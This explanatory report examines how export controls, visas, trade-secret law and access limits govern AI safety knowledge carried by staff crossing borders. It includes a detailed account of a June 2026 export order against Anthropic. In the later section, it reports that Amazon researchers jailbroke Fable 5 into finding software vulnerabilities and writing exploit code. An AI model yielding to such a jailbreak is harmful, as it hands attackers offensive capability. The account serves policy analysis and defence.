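# Cross-border staff mobility and the control of safety-relevant knowledge at frontier AI developers

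## What safety-relevant knowledge do employees carry, and how does it cross borders?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They hire researchers from many countries, move some between offices and lose others to competitors at home and abroad. Some of what these researchers know bears on safety and security, such as where a model's safeguards fail or how to train a better-behaved model. Governments and companies try to control how this knowledge moves through export rules, visas, internal access limits, secrecy law and, in some countries, restrictions on leaving the country. How well these controls work depends a good deal on whether the knowledge is stored in files or in people's memories.

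The frontier can be defined by capability or by computing power. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models at the time of its development. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning.

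The two definitions diverge as methods improve. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a company could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using an eighth of the computation, and its model would fall below California's threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year from 2027. These efficiency gains also explain much of the concern about staff changing employers, since a person who knows the better method can greatly reduce the hardware a new employer needs.

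### Four forms of knowledge

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer. The file is far too large to memorise, so an employee can take the weights only by copying it or by giving someone else the means to copy it. This makes weights the easiest asset to secure, and RAND's benchmarks call for keeping them on servers, with no copies on laptops, as early as the second of five security levels. Source code is harder to contain because researchers keep it on their own machines, and the part that matters to a competitor may be a few lines long, even though a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands.

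Internal documents include design papers, experiment records, slides for management and chat threads. They record the reasoning behind the code and the attempts that failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in coding their discussions with experts, counted knowledge of what does not work as part of an insight's value, along with the fact that some insights can be conveyed in a 30-minute call. Someone can leak a document by photographing a screen, but that is not a workable way to steal model weights.

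Hazardous findings are unfixed weaknesses in a model's safeguards and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers test models before release to learn whether they could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or break into computer systems. Running such a test can release controlled information to the person who runs it, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Under SB 53, large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but they may redact information that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some employees have read the redacted parts. Findings about pathogens can remain dangerous indefinitely, unlike weaknesses in safeguards, which lose most of their danger once the developer repairs them.

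Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. An engineer who has seen several large training runs go wrong gets a feel for which irregularities matter. A tester learns how long to keep trying before concluding that a model cannot do a task. Employees also carry ordinary information in their heads, such as a setting or test result they remember without having a written copy, and the distinction between this and tacit knowledge matters in court.

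These forms of knowledge overlap. One training recipe can exist as code, as a document and as its developers' own knowledge, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not match each type of insight to a single safeguard. The size of an insight is also a poor guide to its value. They give the example of the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying modern language models. Workshop participants thought an idea of that kind could leak through casual talk at a party. Sorting knowledge by form is still useful because the legal instruments treat a file, a remembered fact and a skill differently.

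### Hazardous and protective knowledge

One kind of safety-relevant knowledge is hazardous knowledge, which could cause harm if it leaked. An example is a prompt that reliably gets a model past its safeguards, is known to a handful of testers, and has not yet been patched.

Protective knowledge makes AI systems safer to build and run. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, was once unpublished knowledge of this kind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider an outsider who obtained the technique early. The technique would not have given the outsider a model to run, but it could have improved the alignment (how closely behaviour matches what the makers intend) and usability of every language model trained afterwards.

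The technique in that example made models better behaved but also easier to sell, so a developer has commercial reasons to hold on to protective knowledge. If the company loses when such knowledge spreads, the public does not necessarily lose too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights should stay secret, and they describe the effect of spreading broad capability improvements as highly contested.

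Some knowledge is both hazardous and protective. For example, a method for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon might consist of questions about the steps where an amateur would get stuck, correct answers to grade against, and techniques for drawing out the model's best performance. Another developer could use the method to catch a dangerous model before release, but someone trying to build a weapon could use the questions and answers to get past the hard steps.

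Who receives the knowledge matters as much as what it contains. A stolen training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although they could still sell it to someone better equipped. But a rival that hires a frontier researcher probably has the computing power already, and the researcher brings some of the missing engineering talent along with the recipe.

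### How knowledge travels with people

In US law, whether knowledge crosses a border depends partly on immigration status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. BIS's *Part 772*, the EAR's definitions chapter, defines a foreign person as someone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign companies and governments.

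"Export" has a similarly broad meaning. The U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* defines it to include taking an item out of the country in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the domestic release a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to these rules, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. Under these rules, an employee in San Francisco can therefore export controlled knowledge by explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same room.

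People carry knowledge across national borders by several routes. One is hiring from abroad, where the recruit brings skills learned elsewhere and then gains access to the new employer's files. Security specialists worry that a foreign government may have steered the recruit into the job, a risk that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list as "candidate placement".

An intracompany transfer moves an employee to an office of the same corporate group in another country, usually on a dedicated visa. The employee may keep the same laptop, login and projects while working under a different legal system. New colleagues learn by working alongside the employee, and companies often arrange transfers specifically to pass on tacit skill this way.

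Employees can expose knowledge through remote work and travel without changing jobs. Home offices lack the physical protection of company sites, and researchers take laptops with code on them to conferences, where a friendly stranger can draw out details over dinner. Officials in some countries examine devices at airports under the pretext of a security check. Even a glance at a screen can reveal sensitive information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite trials from 2016 in which hired testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and captured sensitive information by sight in 91 percent of attempts. The trials covered sensitive material in general, so they don't provide a leak rate for AI laboratories.

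When an employee resigns to join a foreign rival, the knowledge leaves for good, and the employer may not know what has gone. Former employees may not realise that something they remember is proprietary. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated former-employee risks as feasible to exploit even for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with a few days and $1,000. The 20-member panel came mostly from security fields and included one specialist in AI research and one in AI safety, so the rating is better evidence about how organisations leak in general than about how often frontier developers do.

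An employee's return to their home country can look the same to the employer but often has other causes, such as family, a university post or an expired visa. The former employer's legal reach may shrink after the move, because the federal trade-secret chapter in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* applies to conduct abroad only if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or US organisation, or if someone committed an act furthering the offence in the United States.

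Current employees on any of these routes are insiders, meaning people with legitimate access. Insider risk is the risk that an insider takes, leaks or misuses what they can access, with or without bad intent. A transfer can be illegitimate even if the person making it has a valid login.

Hacking and model extraction can transfer knowledge without an employee's involvement. A hacker can enter a developer's network through a flaw in its software. In extraction, an outsider sends a model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, without access to the original weights. Outsiders can also infer parts of a design from a model's speed and outputs. Some attacks do involve an employee, such as when an attacker tricks one into giving up a password. A foreign rival that catches up quickly may have hired someone, broken in, copied outputs or made the same advances independently,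 and its progress alone does not show which.

### What each instrument can reach

Export controls require a licence to send certain items or technology to certain destinations or people. The US rules include the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles and their technical data. BIS's definition of technology includes information that people share in speech or learn by visual inspection, but only technology controlled by the rules needs a licence. BIS can also require a licence for a specific transaction by sending an individual company an "is-informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

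Visa rules determine who may enter a country and work there. Access limits are an employer's own restrictions on who can access what. A company that handles controlled technology usually sets them out in a technology control plan, which states who may access the technology and under what conditions. Exit control is a state's power to keep people from leaving. Its most direct form is the exit ban, an order that forbids a named person to leave the country.

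U.S. federal law defines a trade secret as information in any form, tangible or not, that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that derives independent economic value from not being generally known or readily ascertainable. A developer that lets every employee browse its most sensitive documents may weaken a later claim that it took reasonable measures. Some hazardous findings may not qualify because they lack economic value. A discovery about a toxin, for example, could be very dangerous but have no commercial value.

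Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets if they meet the definition, but the personal skills, talents or abilities that the employee develops at work cannot. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for a region that includes California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters.

| Form of knowledge | Export control | Visa rules | Access limits | Trade-secret law | Exit control |
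|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Transfers abroad or to foreign persons, if a rule or letter covers the item | Who may join the staff; not what they copy | Strong for weights on servers; weaker for code on laptops | Both, if the owner guards them | The traveller; not an upload |
| Internal documents | Controlled technology in them, written or spoken | Who may join the staff; not what they read | Who opens them; not later retelling | Secret contents, including memorised facts | The traveller; not an e-mail |
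| Hazardous findings | Findings that amount to controlled technology or technical data | Who may join the test team from abroad | A small group of readers; cannot undo what they learned | Only findings with economic value from secrecy | The holder's departure; not a phone call |
| Tacit skill | Passing on controlled technology; not the skill itself | Whether the holder may come and work; not whether they leave | What a person gets to practise; little after that | Not personal skill | The skill, by keeping its holder in the country |

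Access limits can shape tacit skill while someone is acquiring it. After that, only visa rules and exit controls still affect it, by determining where the person may live and work. They restrict specialists in making models safer as readily as people who know how to defeat the safeguards, and with a method such as the weapons test described above, the same person may well be both.

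## When does US law require a licence to share AI know-how with a colleague?

An employee in the United States can share most AI know-how with a foreign colleague without an export licence. Under BIS's *Part 736*, the EAR's chapter on prohibited transactions, nobody needs a licence unless a rule requires one. Releasing information to a foreign person in the United States, known as a deemed export, therefore needs a licence only if a control covers that information for the recipient's country and no exemption or exception applies.

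An item that is "subject to the EAR" falls under BIS's authority but does not necessarily need a licence. BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter on scope, covers every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, except for a list of exclusions. The Commerce Control List names the goods, software and technology among these that carry specific controls. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is designated EAR99. A company can share EAR99 material with people from most countries, although embargoes, bans on particular recipients and rules about weapons uses still apply.

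### Is the information inside the rules?

The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code. Technology means information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. Information outside that definition is not subject to the EAR, even if the company considers it confidential. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. Section 734.13 excludes object code, the compiled version that a computer runs, so letting a foreign colleague run a program is not by itself a deemed export of its code.

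Conversation can release technology. Under section 734.15, inspection can too, but only if what the person sees reveals technology or source code. Seeing a schematic left open on a desk can meet this test, but walking past a rack of servers normally does not.

Most published information is not subject to the EAR. BIS treats technology as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, whether from a library, an open conference, a website or a subscription that anyone can buy. A draft paper, dataset or algorithm already counts as published when its author sends it to a co-author, a journal's reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, intending it to become public if accepted. But some encryption software and some ready-to-use files for making firearms stay subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online.

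Technology that arises from fundamental research is also outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. University laboratories can rely on this exclusion for much of their work.

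Frontier developers benefit less from the exclusion. Once a company decides to keep a result restricted or proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR. Review before publication is compatible with the exclusion only in a few cases, such as when a sponsor checks solely that a paper does not reveal the sponsor's own confidential information, or when a short delay protects patent rights. Review by a company committee that can block a paper because it would help competitors, or because the finding is dangerous, does not fit those cases. If a developer withholds a new way of defeating safeguards, even for safety reasons, the finding therefore remains subject to export law. It can qualify for the exclusion later if the company lifts the restriction.

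The exclusion also does not cover controlled material used in a research project. If a chip maker's manual contains controlled technology, an engineer needs the same permission to show it to a foreign colleague even when they will publish the results of their joint project openly.

### Who counts as foreign, and from where?

Permanent residents and refugees are not foreign persons, but people who hold only a work visa are. This includes holders of the H-1B visa for specialised occupations and the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability.

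For licensing purposes, a foreign person's country is the one where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. So does a Chinese citizen who more recently gained permanent residency in Canada. Guides for employers tend to simplify this test. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026), a law-firm alert on hiring, refers to the "country of citizenship", and Just Security's article on vetting uses "nationality". An employer that followed either wording would wrongly treat the permanent resident as Chinese.

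Employers have to determine whether a licence is needed before the person starts work. Upadhyay notes that a company filing an H-1B petition must certify either that the worker needs no licence for the technology they will see or that the company will get one before giving access. Civil penalties under the EAR can exceed roughly $374,000 per violation, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

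The big enforcement cases are of little help on sharing know-how with colleagues, though. Upadhyay lists three. The disk-drive maker Seagate received a $300 million penalty for shipments to a restricted foreign company, and the chip-design firm Cadence pleaded guilty over unlawful sales of its tools. Only Boeing's $51 million penalty involved transfers of technical data to foreign persons, and that was defence data.

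### Does that country need a licence?

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3E905, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology. An entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and usually refers to a column of the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for each country and columns for the reasons for control. An export to a country needs a licence if there is a mark where that country's row meets the column.

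Whether sharing know-how requires a licence can depend on the colleague's nationality. According to eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the government's continuously updated online text of one set of controls, most items in the second regional-stability column need a licence for every country except India and the partner countries in group A:1. Releasing such an item to a Chinese colleague would therefore need a licence, while releasing it to an Indian colleague would not, at least on regional-stability grounds.

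Some entries refer to a specific paragraph of the regulations instead of the chart. Those paragraphs may contain their own exemptions for deemed exports, so a compliance officer who reads only the chart can badly misjudge the licence requirements for chip technology.

If sharing with a colleague from that country does require a licence, an exception may still apply. BIS's *Part 740* defines a licence exception as an authorisation to export, on stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence. One exception, TSR, covers some technology that BIS controls only for national security, if the recipient first gives a written assurance about how they will use it. TSR is available for India but not for China. Just Security reports that licence exceptions exist for nationals of partner countries, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, who make up the largest group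 of foreign-trained elite AI researchers.

The remaining cases go to BIS as licence applications. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will be passed on. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work until BIS decides.

### The ITAR are stricter about China

The State Department administers the ITAR, the rules on defence articles. Items that the department exclusively controls are outside the EAR, so a company has to know which rules cover an item before it can apply the right test.

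Both sets of rules treat US permanent residents and refugees like US citizens, but they determine everyone else's nationality differently. Under section 120.50 of the ITAR, releasing technical data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. The engineer who left China and became Canadian is therefore Canadian under the EAR, but both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR, even after renouncing Chinese citizenship.

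The State Department has a policy of denying ITAR licences for China, so it will normally refuse an application to share ITAR technical data with a Chinese national. BIS may also refuse an EAR application for the same person, but it can approve one subject to conditions, such as the safeguards in a technology control plan. An AI company's chance of getting a licence to share information with a Chinese colleague therefore depends heavily on whether the information is merely sensitive commercial technology or falls under the arms rules.

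### The control on model weights, 2025–2026

For almost two years, the Commerce Control List had an entry for AI model weights. The Commerce Department added it in the last days of the Biden administration through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Department issued the rule on 15 January 2025, with effect from 13 January and a main compliance date of 15 May.

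According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, the new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations. The licence requirement applied to every destination, including allies. California later used the same training threshold to define a frontier developer.

The entry would have affected colleagues less than that suggests. The eCFR lists an exemption for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in certain favoured countries. These employees could have worked with the weights whatever their nationality, but a visiting academic could not have claimed the exemption. The entry also covered only the trained parameters, so an engineer could have explained to anyone in the building how to train a model of the same quality without needing a licence under 4E091. That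 knowledge may be more useful to a rival than a copy of last year's weights, because better methods quickly reduce the computing power a model needs.

BIS never enforced the control. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the whole rule. But the text stayed in the regulations, so companies had to decide for themselves how seriously to take it. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine the press release's legal status. The requirement was still in the online regulations on 8 June 2026. When BIS restricted access to two Anthropic models four days later, it did so by individual letter.

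BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Two law firms' summaries, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirm that this removed the entry for weights. Holland & Knight adds that BIS also removed the companion foreign-direct-product rule for weights. Rules of that type extend US controls to things that foreign companies make abroad with US technology. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details of the interim rule could still change.

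The list no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, but they are EAR99 unless another entry describes them. A developer can ordinarily give a foreign employee in California access to them without a licence. The same is true of most of what a training team knows, such as the data mixture, the settings of a training run and why the previous run failed. In February 2026, Upadhyay warned that "certain AI model training parameters" might need prior authorisation, but the entry that best fitted this warning is no longer on the list.

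BIS can bring back a licence requirement for a particular company overnight by sending it an is-informed letter. It also regulates certain activities of US persons anywhere in the world in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and some foreign military-intelligence work. A US citizen who helped with such a project could therefore break the rules without releasing anything to a foreign colleague.

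Most of the list-based controls that matter to AI developers concern hardware: advanced chips, the equipment that makes them, and the technology behind both. The November rule tightened these controls, in part by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the data centre supplies more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This requirement limits the machines a Chinese company can rent, but not what an engineer in San Francisco may tell a Chinese colleague about training a model.

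### Four colleagues and three things to share

Suppose a frontier developer in San Francisco employs a US citizen, a Chinese-born US permanent resident, an Indian citizen on an H-1B visa and a Chinese citizen on an O-1 visa. The two visa holders joined in 2026 and have never held citizenship or permanent residency in any other country. A manager wants to give all four employees a published paper, the company's unpublished training code and controlled chip technology.

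The manager can share all of it with the citizen and the permanent resident without a licence, because neither is a foreign person. The permanent resident's place of birth is irrelevant under both the EAR and the ITAR. But this applies only to releases inside the United States. If the manager e-mails the chip files to the permanent resident while the latter is visiting family in Beijing, that is an ordinary export to China.

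The paper can be shared with anyone without a licence because publication has taken it out of the EAR. The training code is subject to the EAR because the company keeps it secret. However, ordinary training code is classified as EAR99 because no entry on the Commerce Control List covers it, and a deemed export of EAR99 code to an Indian or Chinese national doesn't require a licence. The manager still has to know what is in the repository, since a controlled encryption component or a supplier's confidential data on an unreleased chip would need its own classification.

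"Controlled chip technology" has no single answer, because the treatment of deemed exports varies from entry to entry.

Sending design information for advanced AI chips to China requires a licence for regional-stability reasons, but paragraph (a)(6)(iv) of section 742.6 exempts deemed exports from that requirement. A Chinese colleague in San Francisco may therefore study a design that the company could not e-mail to Shanghai without a licence.

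The rule is stricter for gate-all-around transistors, a structure that chip makers use in their most advanced processes. ECCN 3E905 covers the technology for developing or producing chips with them. eCFR sets out a worldwide licence requirement for this entry on regional-stability grounds, but exempts deemed exports unless the recipient's most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in Country Group D:1 or D:5. China is in both groups and India is in neither, so this requirement applies to the Chinese colleague but not the Indian one. A general licence makes some allowance for staff from countries in these groups who were already in their jobs in September 2024, but someone hired in 2026 would probably need an individual licence.

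Much other chip technology comes under the first national-security column of the Country Chart, which requires a licence for every country except Canada, so both visa holders need one by default. The Indian colleague may be able to use the TSR exception after signing the written assurance, while the Chinese colleague has to wait for a licence from BIS.

| Colleague | Published paper | Unpublished training code | Advanced AI chip design | Gate-all-around technology | Other chip technology in national-security column 1 |
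|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Chinese-born US permanent resident | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Indian citizen, H-1B | No licence | No licence | Exempt as a deemed export | Exempt as a deemed export | Licence, unless an exception such as TSR applies |
| Chinese citizen, O-1 | No licence | No licence | Exempt as a deemed export | Licence | Licence |

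The answers for AI chip design and gate-all-around technology reflect the regional-stability controls as they stood on 8 June 2026. The same technology may also fall under the national-security controls in section 742.4, which have their own conditions. The November rule then changed the licence requirements for advanced chips in section 742.6 and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A company with staff from any affected country would need to confirm that the exemption for deemed exports still applies in the same form.

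### When a model produces the controlled information

The table applies when someone at the company already has the information and decides whether to pass it on. A capable model complicates this because it can generate technical information that nobody at the company has written down or classified. Khawam and Schnabel, who write on export law, argue in Just Security that a model's output can be controlled technology under the EAR or technical data under the ITAR. Whether an output is controlled depends on the particular exchange, and it can be controlled even if the model is not.

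The argument is plausible because control lists describe information by its subject and use, regardless of whether a human wrote it. If a chemist's written instructions for producing a controlled item would need a licence, identical instructions from a model presumably would too. The company running the model would be releasing the information to the employee who typed the question.

The exclusion for published information narrows the argument. Much of what a model can write about weapons repeats textbooks and journal articles, and sharing that material with a colleague releases nothing subject to the EAR. The question is harder when the output goes beyond public sources, for instance by supplying a production step that the literature leaves out. Instructions that do not work are also hard to classify, because they are arguably not "necessary" to produce anything, but the person reading them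 may have no way to tell that they are wrong.

Anyone can buy a subscription to a public chatbot, but that seems a weak reason for a developer to treat an answer that only one user has seen as published. This reasoning does not apply to a model that the company has not released.

Staff run the most sensitive tests, which check whether a model will help with weapons or hacking, on unreleased models. Evaluators look for outputs that the public should never get, often from a version more capable and less restricted than the one the company will sell. Nobody can be sure whether an answer contains controlled information until they have read it, and by then the release has already happened. If a colleague reads the transcript afterwards, that may be another release.

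The company also cannot be sure in advance which rules will apply. An answer about producing a pathogen could be EAR technology, while one about turning it into a weapon could be ITAR technical data. Questions about nuclear weapons can also involve the Department of Energy, which has its own export rules for technology related to producing the special nuclear materials used to make those weapons.

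None of this creates a deemed export for the citizen or the permanent resident in the example. The Indian colleague might need a licence for some tests. The Chinese colleague may have no realistic way to get permission, because of the ITAR's policy of denial. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that developers may have to keep some employees out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from models, though not away from the models in general. They also want developers to log the inputs and outputs of internal models, since file-access records are of little use when a model generates the information on request.

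If they are right, the Chinese colleague can, without a licence, write the code that makes the next model more capable and, in most circumstances, handle its weights, but oddly may have to stay out of the tests that show whether that model could help someone build a weapon.

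## What happened when Washington restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models?

Khawam and Schnabel argue that whether a foreign employee needs a licence depends on what a model produces in a particular exchange. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an is-informed letter to impose a far broader requirement on Anthropic. For 18 days the company needed a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could use its two newest models for any purpose. Its own foreign employees lost access along with its customers.

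### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities for them. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

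The government learned of the Amazon report. According to an official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and News Times published its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

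Anthropic announced the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which confirms that the order covered foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

It is not entirely clear which of Anthropic's employees the order covered. The company wrote of "foreign nationals", which ordinarily includes green card holders. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Just Security describe the order as covering foreign persons, the EAR's term, which excludes permanent residents and refugees. The narrower meaning is more likely because Commerce was acting under the export rules and its next letter expressly referred to deemed exports.

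On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. He wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that safeguards were now adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. The letter's main passage, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), removed the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the requirements again, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

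The second letter did not mention Fable 5. Read literally, it let Anthropic's foreign engineers use Mythos 5 while they still needed a licence for Fable 5, the version of the same model with more safeguards. This lasted four days, until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. It restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations at first, while the company and the government discussed adding others.

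By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warning of serious jailbreaks, joint research and work on a common industry standard. None of these published commitments concerns the nationality or vetting of Anthropic's staff.

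### The legal grounds

Mayer Brown reports that Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 statute behind the EAR, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for specific exports or transfers of anything subject to the EAR. BIS can do so when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, names both provisions in its account of the letter.

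Some commentary on the episode refers to ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, which BIS was not enforcing, but the letter was not based on it. This mattered for staff because that entry exempts permanent employees, and Lutnick's order had no similar exemption until the second letter.

Neither provision fits the whole order well. Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to notify a single company, but it is tied to particular countries, and the order covered foreign nationals from all countries. The ECRA provision on emerging technologies might support a worldwide control, but that part of the statute also sets out an interagency and public-notice process for identifying those technologies.

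On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. In the same letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other developers had received similar letters.

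Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He testified that the order had no interagency review and did not need one, because is-informed letters do not have to go through the process BIS uses for licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). That may be a sufficient answer under section 744.22(b), but it does not explain how the department could treat a model as an emerging technology under the ECRA without the notice the statute calls for.

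### The government's case

Officials had good reason to regard the underlying model as dangerous. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind safeguards, some of which outside researchers had just found a way to bypass.

Reuters, which also saw the June letter, reports that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Mayer Brown criticizes the order's legal basis but accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities give this finding some factual support.

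The official who spoke to Axios also said the government wanted the model locked down until it had strengthened its own national-security systems, which the official thought could take a few weeks. Even a short delay could help, because a tool that finds unknown flaws is most useful to attackers before defenders have used it to find and repair the same flaws. An ordinary rule with public notice would have taken effect too late to provide that delay.

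Anthropic disputes the premise. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak only gave attackers what was already widely available.

These are Anthropic's own tests, and they cover one technique. The company also says someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The results therefore weaken the case for an emergency in June more than the general worry about releasing such a model.

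Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", a reference to reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, handles such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes a worldwide ban hard to explain unless officials were worried about more than the jailbreak.

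A Bloomberg analysis carried by Insurance Journal links the order to growing concern in Washington about insiders at AI companies and the theft of model weights. Days earlier, Senator Jim Banks had urged officials to consider how to protect weights from China. This concern would help explain why the order included Anthropic's staff, since some employees can access the weights, while customers using Fable 5 cannot. But the published accounts of the letter describe a risk of diversion to foreign intelligence services and do not mention evidence against any employee.

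### Is using a model an export?

The most basic legal objection is that there was no export to restrict. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the server and the user receives only the answers. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a policy analyst who read the full letter, makes this his first criticism in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (2026).

BIS's past advice supports him. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website when the order went out.

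The order also seemed to treat the model itself as controlled technology, which would be a first. To count as technology, the models would have to be required for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, long before systems like Claude existed. The firm also offers a narrower reading, that BIS was trying to control the models' offensive output and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. That would bring the order closer to Khawam and Schnabel's theory, but it would not explain why a foreign employee needed a licence to have Fable 5 draft an e-mail.

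The objection is weaker in one respect for Anthropic's staff. An engineer who opens the training code receives source code, which the deemed-export rule covers, and the government has treated weights as technology before. The department can also use an is-informed letter to require a licence for items that are not on any control list. It would therefore have had a stronger case for restricting engineers who handle weights and code than for cutting off customers, or employees who only use the finished product. The June order did not distinguish between these groups.

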